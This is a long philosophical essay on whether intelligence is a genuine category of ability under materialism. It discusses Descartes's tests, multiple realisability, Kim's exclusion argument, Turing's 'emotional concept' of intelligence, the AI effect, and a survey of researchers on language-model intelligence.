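# Whether intelligence is a separate category of ability if it is fully explicable in physical terms

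## The question and the terms it turns on

Intelligence is the ability people credit to someone who plans a journey, follows an argument or repairs an unfamiliar machine. According to materialism, the dominant view in science today, everything is physical. Intelligence is then a physical process like digestion, although it involves nerve cells exchanging electrical and chemical signals rather than acid and enzymes breaking down proteins. Yet almost everyone puts solving a problem in a different class from digesting a meal. Does this distinction have any basis beyond the fact that brains produce answers and stomachs produce nutrients?

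If intelligent abilities form a real category, finding one of them in a system should help us predict what else the system can do, and there could be a science of intelligence itself. If they do not, "intelligence" may be little more than a word for results that people happen to value.

### The argument from shared mechanism

There is a short argument that results are all there is to go on:

1. Every ability, including every ability that people call intelligent, comes wholly from physical parts and their organisation.
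2. So intelligent abilities contain no non-physical ingredient that other abilities lack.
3. If intelligent abilities contain no such ingredient, then nothing except their outputs distinguishes them from other abilities.
4. So nothing except their outputs distinguishes intelligent abilities from other abilities.

The further claim that intelligence is just one more physical ability, like walking or digesting, needs its own defence. Walking and digesting also differ in their outputs, and nobody puts walking in a special category for that reason, but some differences in output might be systematic enough to justify a separate category.

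Premise 3 is the more serious problem. Premise 1 is materialism applied to abilities, and premise 2 follows from it. Premise 3 moves from "no non-physical ingredient" to "no difference except in outputs", which does not follow in general. A pendulum clock and a quartz watch are both physical and both tell the time, but they work quite differently inside. A defender of the argument therefore needs the narrower claim that no difference in physical organisation separates intelligent abilities from the rest, which may be true but is not implied by materialism.

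The roboticist Oliver Brock (2024), a materialist, distinguishes intelligence from other computation by its mechanism. *Intelligence as Computation* argues that every form of intelligence needs a physical realisation, a thought in a brain as much as a calculation on a chip, and criticises colleagues who use "physical intelligence" for what the body does, as if brains were not physical. Brock infers that it matters little where in an agent a computation happens, and proposes to ask how it happens. He hypothesises that intelligence is a subset of all computations, one that combines several types of computing (digital, analog, mechanical) and relies on principles that other computations do not use. He prefers mechanism to behaviour partly because behaviour can vary without limit as the surroundings change, while the mechanism has to fit within one physical agent. Brock concedes that nobody has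 yet determined the principles, so he has not refuted premise 3 for the case of intelligence. But his position is coherent, which is enough to show that a thoroughgoing materialist can reject the premise.

### Ability, disposition, output, reduction

An ability here means anything a system can do under suitable conditions, whether or not it is doing it now. A tennis player miles from the nearest court still has the ability to serve. The example comes from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010), which calls this a general ability and contrasts it with the specific ability of a player standing at the line with racket and ball.

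The same entry uses the word more narrowly, counting a power as an ability only if it relates an agent to an action. Speaking French is then an ability, but understanding French is not, and a stomach has no abilities. This restriction is useful in debates about free will, but here it would put the thinker and the stomach in different classes by definition, before anyone had looked for a difference between them. It would also make the answer depend on what counts as an "agent" and an "action", and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concedes that the boundaries of both are contentious and vague. This report therefore uses "ability" in the broader sense, which includes what a stomach can do.

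A disposition is a tendency to respond in a certain way when the right trigger comes along, as glass tends to break and sugar to dissolve. Vetter, in *Are Abilities Dispositions?*, points out that a vase remains fragile even in bubble wrap, and also that plenty of dispositions are not abilities in any ordinary sense, such as a readiness to get angry when provoked. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), offers a way to write the difference down. To a first approximation, a disposition is a list of conditionals that link inputs to outputs:

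- If input *i*₁ occurs, the system produces output *o*₁.
- If input *i*₂ occurs, the system produces output *o*₂, and so on.

For a capacity, which is Block's word for roughly what "ability" means here, the conditionals also mention the system's internal state:

- If the system is in state *s*ₐ and input *i*ₐ occurs, it produces output *o*ₐ, and so on.

Someone given curare, a drug that paralyses the muscles, has no disposition to answer questions but keeps the capacity, because she would answer them if her muscles worked. A clever person who plays dumb also keeps a capacity she isn't disposed to use, because she would give clever answers if her motives were different.

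An output is what a system does, or would do, in response to an input. A student who guesses may get the same ten questions right as a student who knows the subject, but they differ in how they would have answered ten other questions. Two systems therefore have the same outputs only if they would respond alike to every input, including those they never receive. When the argument from shared mechanism leaves outputs as the only difference between two systems, that difference is still a large one.

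Reduction means explaining a higher-level property or capacity wholly by lower-level physical parts and their organisation, as physicists explain the temperature of a gas by the motion of its molecules. Similarly, anyone who knows the weights and wheels of a mechanical clock and how the wheels mesh can work out why the hands go round, without adding a separate timekeeping ingredient. The explanation must include how the parts are organised, because a heap of the same wheels would not keep time.

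### Three meanings of "separate category"

Calling intelligence a separate category might mean that it involves a non-physical substance or force, which digestion does not need. Premise 1 excludes this.

Second, intelligence may be a real kind at a higher level of description, meaning that the abilities in the group share something that explains or predicts more about them than the grouping itself does. Philosophers usually call such groups natural kinds, although many also accept artefact kinds and social kinds. Khalidi (2024), in *Natural Kinds*, contrasts "dog" and "hurricane" with "round and green things". Granny Smith apples, unripe oranges and some tennis balls are all round and green, but nothing else follows from that, whereas knowing that an animal is a dog supports many further predictions.

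Intelligence might instead be a convenient grouping. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* (2008) lists culinary vegetables, altars and cars manufactured in Germany as categories that are not arbitrary but reflect human interests more than the structure of nature. Grouping tomatoes with carrots, for example, is useful in cooking but not in botany.

Philosophers disagree about how strict the test for a real kind should be. Some require sharp boundaries, like those between chemical elements. No atom lies between chlorine, with seventeen protons, and argon, with eighteen. Intelligence would very probably fail this test, and so might biological species, whose status the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls controversial. Khalidi favours a looser account, on which members of a kind share a cluster of causally connected properties, with no single property necessary for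 membership. Even a distinction based on convention can pass this looser test. In many societies, unmarried men differ from married men in life expectancy, political views and rates of imprisonment, none of which is part of the definition of marriage. The looser standard seems fairer for intelligence, since a strict one would also exclude much of biology.

Intelligence could still fail this standard. Khalidi observes that if researchers define intelligence as whatever an IQ test measures, the claim that the test measures intelligence becomes circular. To avoid this, they need to find other properties that go with intelligence and that the test does not itself measure. In *What Kind of Kind Is Intelligence?*, Serpico examines the general cognitive ability that psychometricians infer from test scores and concludes that there is no need to treat intelligence as a kind at all. But he is discussing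 a quantity that varies from person to person, much as height does. Block distinguishes this from another sense of the word, in which being intelligent means having thought or reason at all. The comparison with digestion concerns this second sense. A sceptic about the quantity could still hold that people have a capacity for thought or reason that stomachs lack.

### Descartes's two tests and La Mettrie's reply

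René Descartes made the classic case for a separate substance in Part V of *Discourse on the method* (1637), after a long mechanical account of physiology. On his account, the heart's heat and the arrangement of its parts make it move as necessarily as a clock. The heart sends some of its heat through the arteries to the stomach, along with fluid parts of the blood that help dissolve food, so digestion needs no soul. Sleep, dreams, memory, and movements that suit an animal's hunger and the objects around it don't need one either. He thought nobody could tell a machine with the organs and outward form of an ape from a real ape.

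Descartes proposed two tests for distinguishing a machine in human form from a human being, which the philosopher Keith Gunderson later named the language test and the action test. Descartes allowed that a machine might utter words, and even fitting ones when someone touched it in a particular place, such as crying out that it was hurt. But he thought it would fail the language test because it could never arrange words in varied ways to reply to whatever people said in its presence, as even the dullest human beings can. Parrots fail this test although they have the organs for speech, whereas people born deaf and mute, who lack the use of those organs, invent signs of their own.

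The action test concerns conduct in general. A machine might do many things as well as a person or better, but its failures at others would reveal that it acted only from the arrangement of its organs. Descartes had in mind a clock, which measures time more exactly than people can but does nothing else. Erion (2001), in *The cartesian test for automatism*, reads this as a test of common sense, while a traditional reading treats it as a test of whether an agent acts on principles. On either reading, passing requires breadth rather than a single brilliant performance.

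From here Descartes argued that the mind is immaterial. He called reason a "universal instrument" that serves on every occasion, while a bodily organ needs a particular arrangement for each particular action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning impossible for all practical purposes, for one machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything that happens in a life. Since human beings do cope, he concluded that their reason does not come from the arrangement of their organs. He held that the rational soul cannot arise from the power of matter and that God must create it expressly.

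The weak point is the idea that each action needs its own arrangement. An adding machine with a handful of wheels gives the right total for millions of sums without a separate part for each. Arithmetic is a narrow field, so this does not prove that some mechanism could handle all the occurrences of life, but it does show that many different responses don't require many different organs. Descartes was also wrong that machines would fail the language test, since computer programs now reply aptly to sentences that no one prepared them for.

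The French physician Julien Offray de La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine* (1747), kept Descartes's mechanical account of animals and extended it to people. He wrote that the brain "has its muscles for thinking, as the legs have muscles for walking", which is very nearly the comparison between problem-solving and digestion. He held that the springs of the human machine differ in position and strength, but never in nature. Much of his evidence is medical, such as the effects of fever, opium, coffee and hunger on how people think. This evidence is weaker than he supposed, because Descartes also held that the soul is closely united with the body, and could expect it to be affected by changes in the body.

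Gunderson (1964), in *Descartes, La Mettrie, Language, and Machines*, singles out two of La Mettrie's proposals that bear more directly on the tests. One is to send a young ape to a skilled teacher of the deaf, who might teach it to speak. The other builds on the work of the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson, who had made a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck that appeared to eat and digest. La Mettrie thought a mechanical talking man would take more skill than either but should no longer be considered impossible. Both proposals were speculation in 1747, and he admitted that he could not see what connects thought with matter.

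Descartes made one claim about what people can do and another about what enables them to do it, and only the second needs an immaterial mind. Even if La Mettrie was right about the soul, it may still be true that some systems respond suitably across an open range of situations while others manage only the few that their parts happen to fit. La Mettrie himself kept a similar distinction. He wrote that the excellence of reason depends on its force, extent and clarity, and that a "soul of clay" that grasped the relations among countless difficult ideas would be worth more than a stupid soul made of the most precious elements. He thought a person differs from an ape as an elaborate planetary clock differs from a watch, by having more wheels and springs. Whether this physical difference amounts to a real kind depends on whether flexible conduct has some organisation in common wherever it occurs,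 or comes from unrelated mechanisms that handle the same situations.

### Intelligence, consciousness and three views

The questions above about intelligence can be asked separately from questions about consciousness, the fact that there is something it is like to taste coffee or to be in pain. Someone can ask whether and how a system reasons without deciding whether it feels anything, and a complete theory of problem-solving might leave pain unexplained. Descartes connected the two sets of questions because he thought both thinking and feeling depended on the soul.

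On the performance view, whether a system is intelligent depends only on its actual and possible outputs. On the observer view, it depends partly on how observers respond to the system. Block finds this suggestion silly, because whether a machine thinks would then depend on how gullible its judges are. On the process view, which Block calls "psychologism" and defends, whether a system is intelligent depends on both its outputs and how it produces them.

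The process view is the one that directly denies premise 3. Block claims only that at least one way of producing the right outputs does not count as intelligent, which allows for intelligent beings that work differently from humans. He imagines Martians who trade with people, write for human journals and enjoy human films, but whose psychology turns out to depend on quite different mechanisms. He says it would be crude chauvinism to deny them intelligence for that reason.

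## What a physical explanation does to the thing explained

The conversation of Ned Block's Martians would have a different physical explanation from human conversation. Whether both explanations would concern the same ability depends partly on what happens to a property when it is explained physically. Sometimes the thing turns out never to have existed, which philosophers call elimination. Many eighteenth-century chemists held that burning materials give off a substance called phlogiston. After Antoine Lavoisier explained burning as combination with oxygen, chemists gradually concluded that phlogiston did not exist. They still accepted that things burn, and rejected only the substance that the old theory had added to explain it.

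If materialism is true, Descartes's rational soul, like phlogiston, does not exist. Intelligence is more like burning, the phenomenon that people wanted to explain in the first place, so it survives the explanation. What sort of category it is remains open, because physical explanations do not affect the status of every phenomenon in the same way.

### Temperature, life and jade

In an ideal gas, whose molecules take up negligible room and do not attract one another, temperature depends only on how energetically the molecules move about:

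mean kinetic energy per molecule = (3/2) × *k* × *T*

Here *T* is the temperature in kelvins, counted from absolute zero, and *k* is Boltzmann's constant, about 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Argon atoms are ten times as heavy as helium atoms, so at the same temperature they move about a third as fast but have the same mean kinetic energy.

Few reductions in science are as complete as the reduction of temperature to molecular motion, yet the laws of temperature still hold. Two bodies in contact still end up at the same temperature. The pressure of a gas in a rigid container still doubles when its absolute temperature doubles, because faster molecules strike the walls harder and more often. An engineer can use these laws without tracking individual molecules. Kistler, in *The Material Mind*, points out that one temperature can give a flammable gas several dispositions at once, such as the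 dispositions to be at a certain pressure and to explode.

Many chemists and physiologists of the early nineteenth century thought that living things contained a vital force that lifeless matter lacked. Processes that had seemed to need this force turned out not to. In 1828 Friedrich Wöhler made urea, a substance found in urine, without a kidney, and in 1897 Eduard Buchner fermented sugar with yeast juice that contained no living cells. Biologists gave up the vital force but kept the distinction between living and lifeless things, although they still disagree about where to draw it. They disagree about whether a virus is alive, for example, because it carries genes and evolves but cannot reproduce without a host cell.

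The category is useful even though its boundary is disputed. Anyone who learns that a speck in pond water is a living cell can predict that it has a membrane, keeps its hereditary information in DNA and builds proteins on ribosomes. These predictions work largely because all known cells share ancestors. Millikan (2021), in *Historical Kinds and the "Special Sciences"*, distinguishes historical kinds, which include biological species, from "eternal" kinds such as the chemical elements. Samples of silver from any place or time are alike because of their intrinsic nature, whereas cats are alike partly because they share a history. If life is also a historical kind, biologists could not safely assume that organisms that arose separately on another planet would have DNA.

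People carved jade for thousands of years before nineteenth-century mineralogists found that the name covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, with different structures. Jewellers still sell jade, but Kim (1992), in *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction*, uses the discovery to question how well samples can support a generalisation such as "jade is green". Suppose that people have examined millions of green samples and then learn from the records that every one was jadeite. The samples are strong evidence that jadeite is green, but Kim argues that they are no evidence about nephrite, even though each was a piece of green jade.

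A category is projectible when finding a feature in some of its members gives a reason to expect it in the next one. Jade fails this test, but not merely because it can be divided in two. Emeralds can also be divided, into African and non-African, yet a green African emerald is good evidence about the others because all emeralds are alike in the relevant way. Kim groups jade with tables and adding machines, which certainly exist although no science has laws about them as such.

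### One property, many mechanisms

Quite different mechanisms often seem able to produce the same ability. In *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*, Block (1996) describes a multiplying machine with one part that adds, another that subtracts 1 and a third that checks for zero. To multiply 4 by 3, the machine can add 4 to a running total, subtract 1 from the 3, and repeat until the 3 has become 0. Engineers can build the parts from different circuits, and the machine will still multiply. Philosophers call this multiple realisability, and they call the physical mechanisms the realisers of the higher-level property.

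The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied the idea to the mind in 1967, in a passage that Kim quotes. Putnam argued that anyone who identifies pain with a brain state has to find one physical-chemical state that occurs in mammals, reptiles and octopuses whenever they are in pain, and that cannot occur in any creature unable to feel pain. He thought it very unlikely that such a state exists.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, built on this a defence of every science other than physics. On the classical account, reducing a law of psychology or economics to physics takes three kinds of statement:

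- the law itself, which links two higher-level conditions: *S*₁ → *S*₂
- bridge laws, which match each condition with a physical one: *S*₁ ↔ *P*₁ and *S*₂ ↔ *P*₂
- a physical law that does the corresponding work: *P*₁ → *P*₂

Fodor's example is Gresham's law, the economists' rule that bad money drives out good. If two coins have the same face value but one contains less silver, people spend that one and hoard the other. The law concerns monetary exchanges, which can involve strings of wampum, dollar bills, or a signature on a cheque. Each exchange is a physical event, but the only physical description that fits all monetary exchanges and nothing else is an enormous list of the form "*P*₁ or *P*₂ or *P*₃ ...", and that list does not appear in any law of physics. If economists gave each physical form of money its own category, they would have no general law to state.

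Fodor therefore separates two claims. He accepts token physicalism, which holds that every event that any science describes is a physical event, but rejects type physicalism, which adds that every property in the laws of any science is a physical property. In his terms, the first premise of the argument from shared mechanism implies that every intelligent act is a physical event, but leaves open whether intelligent acts share a physical property or something else that only a higher-level science would describe.

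Block repeats Putnam's example of the kind of pattern a higher-level science might describe. A rigid round peg one inch across will not go through a square hole whose diagonal is one inch. Someone could explain this for a particular metal peg and wooden board by tracking every particle in them. An explanation based on rigidity and geometry covers pegs of wood, metal and glass, but it cannot explain why a given peg is rigid or what happens if it crumbles. Block concedes that this explanation relies mostly on geometry, so the example doesn't prove that psychology has comparable laws.

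None of this puts anything beyond physical explanation. Fodor thought the main point of reduction was to find the mechanisms by which events conform to higher-level laws, and one law may have many such mechanisms. Sober (1999), in *The Multiple Realizability Argument Against Reductionism*, criticises the common belief that multiple realisability shows that physics cannot explain everything the other sciences explain.

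### Kim's dilemma

Kim grants that mental states have many realisers and argues that this counts against a general science of them. Suppose the only possible realisers of pain are brain state *H* in humans, *R* in reptiles and *M* in Martians. Then a creature is in pain exactly when it is in *H* or *R* or *M*. Since the laws of nature guarantee that pain and this list of states always go together, Kim thinks they must have the same scientific standing. If "*H* or *R* or *M*" is a proper category, psychologists can reduce pain to it, and having many realisers does not prevent the reduction. If the list is too mixed to be a proper category, then pain is not a proper category either.

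Kim finds the second conclusion more compelling, for the same reason that jade was divided into two minerals. Suppose that sharp pains at random intervals make people anxious because of how human brains work. Martian brains work differently, so the human evidence gives no reason to expect anxious Martians. General psychology then divides into human, reptile and Martian psychology, each with its own physical explanation. Millikan reaches a similar conclusion about humans, apes, Martians and robots, and adds that the members of a real category must be alike for a single reason. Jadeite and nephrite share many features, but for different reasons.

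Block's example of sleep-inducing drugs comes closer to intelligence, because the category is defined entirely by a result. Secobarbital and diazepam both put people to sleep, but they are chemically different and work in different ways. If laboratory tests showed that secobarbital causes cancer, that would be little reason to expect the same of diazepam. Grouping abilities by the answers they produce risks creating a similar category, in which a finding about one member may not apply to the others.

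### Why different mechanisms may still be alike

Kim's argument works only if the realisers of a property are thoroughly different from one another, and Block doubts that they usually are. His "Disney Principle" is that the laws of nature limit how something fitting a given description can be made. Teacups think and talk in Walt Disney's films, but a real thinking thing needs more structure than a teacup. The limits may be tight for something as demanding as thought, and things that meet them will share the features they require. Block guesses, for instance, that nothing wholly liquid or gaseous could think.

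Natural selection, learning and deliberate design then lead different systems to the few solutions that remain. Eyes have evolved more than once, though less often than biologists used to believe. Any eye has to carry light to a sensitive surface without destroying the information in it, and only some materials are transparent enough to do this. So someone who knows only that an organ is an eye can predict a good deal about how it is built. "Eye" is a functional kind, a category whose members belong to it because of what they do, but it supports predictions that its definition does not contain.

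Block's best psychological case comes from Roger Shepard, who studied how readily animals and people extend a response from one stimulus to similar ones. For example, a person who has enjoyed an unfamiliar fruit will try similar fruits sooner than different ones. In all the data that Shepard examined, including data on colours in pigeons and Morse code in people, this tendency fell off roughly exponentially with psychological distance, so each equal step reduced it by about the same proportion. Shepard also showed that, given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the same curve into it. Block would therefore expect to find the curve in the next evolved creature, and even in an all-purpose artificial one. Pigeons and people share distant ancestors, so we cannot tell from the data alone whether the likeness comes from the task or from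 descent. The engineering argument supports the prediction about machines better than the data do.

Other features depend on the particular mechanism. American air force dentists in the Second World War noticed that pilots in unpressurised planes felt pain connected with old dental work done without a local anaesthetic. People who have lost a hand may feel it being touched when something touches their cheek, because adjacent areas of the brain receive signals from the hand and the cheek. There is no reason to expect either effect in a creature with a differently built nervous system.

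Block concludes that being a real category is a matter of degree and depends on what one wants to predict. Perceiving creatures form a good category for predicting how they generalise, but a poor one for predicting phantom sensations. He concedes to Kim that there may be no science of all *possible* perceivers, and admits that nobody knows how strong the constraints are. He also warns that it is easy to invent evolutionary reasons for a feature. For example, one might expect selection to make pain distracting so that creatures attend to its source, but a person running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the pain.

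Temperature is another reason not to infer too much from differences among realisers. The formula above holds for gases, but in a solid, atoms vibrate about fixed positions, and the space inside a hot, evacuated oven has a temperature although it contains only radiation. Yet the oven walls and the radiation settle at the same temperature, because in any such system temperature measures how quickly the number of possible microscopic arrangements grows as energy is added. Kim could answer that the walls and the radiation are therefore alike in the respect that matters. That seems right, but the likeness is very abstract, and comparing their materials would not have revealed it. The dilemma is a problem only for categories whose members share no such organisation.

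Philosophers also dispute how often multiple realisation happens. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* notes that some reductionists now question whether mental states have many realisers, and Rosenberg (2001), in *On Multiple Realization and the Special Sciences*, responds to Lawrence Shapiro, who denies that multiple realisation is widespread in nature. Much of the dispute depends on what counts as a different realiser. A clock with brass wheels and one with steel wheels differ physically but keep time in the same way. Kim (2005), in *Physicalism, or Something Near Enough*, holds that two realisers that behave alike causally should count as one.

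Apparent cases of multiple realisation exist within our own species. Block says that people's brains implement reading in different ways and that capacities lost through brain injury often return with a new neural basis, although he notes that newer results challenge the older picture of a highly adaptable brain. Kim replies that neuroscientists search for the neural basis of human abilities because they believe, probably with good reason, that it does not differ very much between people. Strict counting creates a problem for both sides. It leaves fewer cases of multiple realisation, which makes a single mechanism for each ability more plausible. But the mechanisms differ most in the remaining cases, so Kim's worry about carrying findings across is strongest there.

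### Whether the physical level does all the causing

Even a well-unified category might seem idle if its physical realisers did all the work. People ordinarily suppose that someone found the exit because she worked out where it was. Kim's exclusion argument threatens that "because". It uses four assumptions, which Kim states roughly as follows:

- Closure: if a physical event has a cause at a given time, it has a physical cause at that time.
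- Exclusion: if an event has a sufficient cause, no distinct event at the same time is also its cause, unless two causes each bring it about independently, as when two bullets strike a victim at once.
- Dependence: a person's physical state determines her mental state.
- Distinctness: mental properties are not physical properties.

Suppose that noticing the rain (*M*) causes someone to decide to take an umbrella (*M\**). The argument then runs:

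1. The decision *M\** depends on a brain state, *P\**. Once *P\** is there, *M\** must be there too, whatever came before.
2. So *M* can bring about *M\** only by bringing about *P\**.
3. But *M* also depends on a brain state, *P*, and *P* is enough to bring about *P\**.
4. *P\** now has two distinct causes, *M* and *P*. By exclusion, one of them has to go.
5. If *P* went, *P\** would have no physical cause, contrary to closure. So *M* goes.

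On the resulting picture *P* causes *P\**, while noticing and deciding follow one another like the successive shadows of a moving car.

*Exclusion Excluded* (Weslake, 2024) presents the problem as a choice among claims that cannot all be true, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mind and the Causal Exclusion Problem* sorts positions by which claim they reject. People who believe in an immaterial mind that acts on the body reject closure, reductionists reject distinctness, and epiphenomenalists accept that mental properties cause nothing. Philosophers who want to keep both mental causes and distinct mental properties usually reject exclusion.

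They argue that two causes compete only if they are independent of each other, like the two bullets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* gives the example of a man who steps on a woman's toe. Both the man and his foot hurt her, and neither excludes the other as a cause, because the foot is part of the man. Similarly, a mental property's causal powers may be included among those of its physical realiser. Suppose an alarm rings whenever the air is hotter than 60 °C. If it rings at 63 °C, "being at 63 °C" and "being above 60 °C" don't compete as causes. The more general description is also more informative in one respect, since we can infer from it that the alarm would have rung at 65 °C too.

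Critics of Kim add that his argument would apply far beyond the mind. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it threatens every property with many physical realisers, including those that biologists and geologists treat as causes. That makes it hard to believe that the exclusion principle holds in the form the argument needs, though Kim does not see how anyone could successfully challenge it. But the objection does not explain how higher-level causes work, and phrases such as "nothing over and above" do not explain it either unless someone says how the levels are related.

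This disagreement matters less for intelligence than one might expect, because Kim thinks that cognitive properties can probably be reduced, unlike felt qualities such as the hurtfulness of pain. To reduce a cognitive property, investigators define it by its typical causes and effects, then find the physical state that plays that role in a particular population, called its realiser. Each instance of the property is an instance of its realiser, with all the realiser's causal powers. An act of reasoning can then cause behaviour, as common sense supposes, because it is a brain process that causes behaviour. But Kim denies that reasoning *in general* has a single set of causal powers if its realisers vary. The exclusion argument therefore leads back to his earlier dilemma, and to the question of what the realisers have in common.

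### A test for a category

The disputants agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Fodor wants categories that support generalisations, Kim wants categories that carry evidence from one member to the next, and Millikan wants a common reason why they do so. Together these demands suggest a practical test: does knowing that a system belongs to the category let us predict more about it? For some further feature *B*, this means asking whether

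P(system has *B*, given background knowledge and membership) > P(system has *B*, given background knowledge alone)

The feature *B* must not be part of the category's definition, or the test becomes circular, as it does when researchers define intelligence by IQ scores. The background knowledge must also not include a complete physical description, since someone who knew the motion of every molecule would learn nothing from a thermometer. The test is hardest when observers find *B* in systems that work one way and then look for it in members of the category that work another way.

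Hardly any category is completely useless for predicting what its members are like. Block thinks that even a million pieces of green jadeite give a slight reason to expect nephrite to be green, because one real resemblance makes another a little more likely. The useful questions are which features category membership helps predict, and how much it helps.

Intelligence would resemble temperature if all intelligent systems, whatever they were made of, shared some quantity or form of organisation that explained their various abilities. Performance on one set of tasks would then help predict performance on very different tasks in people, octopuses and machines, and the same laws would hold for all of them.

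To resemble life, intelligence would have to be a cluster of abilities that usually occur together for connected reasons, with no extra ingredient and no sharp boundary. People could then disagree about borderline cases without doubting the central ones. Predicting one of these abilities from the others might work well for humans and related animals but be less reliable for a system with a different history, just as predicting that a living thing has DNA would be less reliable on another planet.

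If intelligence were like jade, unrelated mechanisms would produce results similar enough to share a name. It would still be true, and often useful, to say that a system is intelligent. But its success at chess or conversation would give little reason to expect any other ability until somebody found out which mechanism it had. Predictions could then be based on the mechanism, and knowing that the system is intelligent would add almost nothing to them.

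## Whether an ability stops counting as intelligent once it is understood

Finding out how a system works can make the word "intelligent" unnecessary for predicting what it will do. Many people go further and decide that the system was never intelligent. The mathematician Alan Turing described this reaction in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. Its last section is titled "Intelligence as an emotional concept".

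According to Turing, how far we regard something as behaving intelligently is "determined as much by our own state of mind and training" as by the thing's properties. We tend not to see intelligence in behaviour that we can explain and predict, or that seems to have little plan behind it. Two people may therefore disagree about whether the same object is intelligent because one of them has found out its rules. The condition about a plan rules out things like a fair die, which is unpredictable but which no one considers intelligent.

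In *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*, the philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes in full a small experiment that Turing suggested. It uses a "paper machine", a set of rules that a person carries out with pencil and paper, which was the only sort of computer freely available at the time. The rules are good enough to produce a passable game of chess. Three people take part: A and C, who are rather poor players, and B, who works the machine. C plays against an opponent in another room, either A or the machine, and may find it quite hard to tell which. Turing had tried a less tidy version himself, and wrote that playing a paper machine gives a definite feeling of pitting one's wits against something alive.

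B, who looks up every move in the rules, has no such feeling. C's impression might be a mistake that B can correct. Or the impressions of people like C might be part of what makes something intelligent, as the observer view holds.

### Intelligence compared with colour

Proudfoot attributes a version of the observer view to Turing. On her reading, an "emotional concept" is what philosophers now call a response-dependent concept, one whose correct use depends partly on how observers react. Proudfoot (2014), in *Turing's Three Senses of "Emotional"*, compares intelligence with colour. Response-dependence theorists hold that an object is red only if it looks red, so a description of light waves alone would leave out part of what redness is. The corresponding formula for intelligence is:

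*x* is intelligent if and only if, in normal conditions, *x* appears intelligent to normal subjects.

In *An Analysis of Turing's Criterion for 'Thinking'* (2022), Proudfoot derives a narrower criterion for computers from Turing's later imitation game, in which a hidden computer tries to pass for a person:

*x* is intelligent if, in the actual world, in an unrestricted imitation game, *x* appears intelligent to an average interrogator.

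"Unrestricted" means that the interrogator may raise almost any topic. The criterion uses "if" rather than "if and only if" because Turing accepted that an intelligent machine might fail the test. "In the actual world" excludes logically possible machines that nobody could build.

None of this makes intelligence a matter of taste. A tomato stays red under a blue lamp, because blue light is not a normal condition for judging colour. Similarly, a machine is not intelligent just because it fools one gullible judge. Proudfoot argues that the game also offsets people's tendency to see human qualities in machines, because the judge has to compare a machine with a person. In early contests of this kind, interrogators became extremely suspicious because they were so anxious not to mistake a machine for a human.

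On this criterion, a machine does not stop being intelligent when an engineer works out its rules, because the average interrogator is not an expert on machines. So even a sophisticated observer view gives little support to the idea that understanding an ability stops it from counting as intelligent. But the choice of observer is odd, because it excludes the people best able to spot a difference. We trust people with normal colour vision about red because they can tell apart things that others confuse. A defender could reply that experts might recognise a machine by signs unrelated to thinking, such as its typing speed.

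Other readers of Turing dispute this interpretation. Peter Millican thinks Turing was warning against prejudice rather than saying what intelligence is. Proudfoot replies that nothing else in that section of Turing's report links emotional concepts with bias, and that Turing used a different phrase, "purely emotional", for irrational objections to thinking machines.

Proudfoot reports Michael Wheeler's criticism that her interpretation assumes one version of response-dependence. The choice of version affects whether intelligence could be a real kind. In one version, being red is looking red to normal observers. In another, our responses only settle which property the word "red" names, and physicists might describe that property without mentioning observers. If intelligence works the second way, people's impressions pick out the category without creating it, and scientists could still discover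 what its members have in common.

### The AI effect

When machines master a task that seemed to need intelligence, people often decide that the task never needed it. This is called the AI effect, and people joke that artificial intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet. Turing described the same reaction in a 1952 radio discussion, saying that anyone who could see cause and effect working themselves out in a *brain* would regard the process as "unimaginative donkey-work" rather than thinking.

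Chess, the standard example, was a model of intellectual activity in the 1940s. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue played it largely by search, following huge numbers of possible move sequences and scoring the resulting positions. In February 1996 it won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, but lost the match. It won a rematch the next year. Two days after the first match, the New York Times quoted the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who said, "My God, I used to think chess required thought," and added that he now realised it didn't.

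Hofstadter had a reason for this change, although it can look like altering the test after a machine has passed it. He added that Kasparov might still be a deep thinker, and that a machine could play chess without deep thinking, as an aeroplane flies without flapping its wings. A person who plays chess well can also read a map and explain a joke, but Deep Blue could do neither. Observers therefore learned that success at chess alone is weaker evidence of a system's other abilities than they had supposed. That is a good reason to stop using chess as a test of intelligence, but it does not suggest that the category is empty, because Kasparov's abilities still occurred together as before.

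Understanding how a machine works would be a much worse reason to stop calling it intelligent. An unidentified flying object stops being one once someone identifies it as a weather balloon, although the balloon hasn't changed. If "intelligent" meant "impressive and not yet explained", it would work the same way, and humans would stop being intelligent once neuroscientists had explained how the brain works. The AI effect is a fact about how people speak. To conclude from it that intelligence is not a real category, one would have to show that people had no better reason than familiarity for withdrawing the word, but in the case of chess they had a better reason.

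### What researchers say about language models

A large language model is a program trained on a vast body of text to predict the next token, a word or part of one. In *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) asked researchers whether systems built on such models are intelligent. They recruited people in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields through mailing lists and social media, and received 303 complete responses between November 2024 and January 2025. Another 86 people started the survey but did not finish it, and many dropped out after the questions about their background.

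Respondents picked the criteria that mattered to their own notion of intelligence. Of the ten criteria in the main analysis, they most often picked generalisation (86%), followed by adaptability and reasoning (83% each). For each of these three, between 54% and 59% said current models lacked it. About 71% disagreed that current systems were intelligent, and about 60% expected to say the same of future systems based on similar technology. Given a list of living and artificial things, respondents called language models intelligent less often than ants but more often than amoebas.

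Opinion varied with experience. About 56% of students and 48% of postdoctoral researchers considered the models intelligent, but only about 23% of senior researchers and 14% of computational linguists did. This is consistent with Turing's remark that we are less tempted to see intelligence in what we can explain, but specialists also know more about how the models fail, which could also explain the pattern. The 16% of respondents who aimed to create intelligent technology were more likely to call current systems intelligent, though they presumably understand the technology too.

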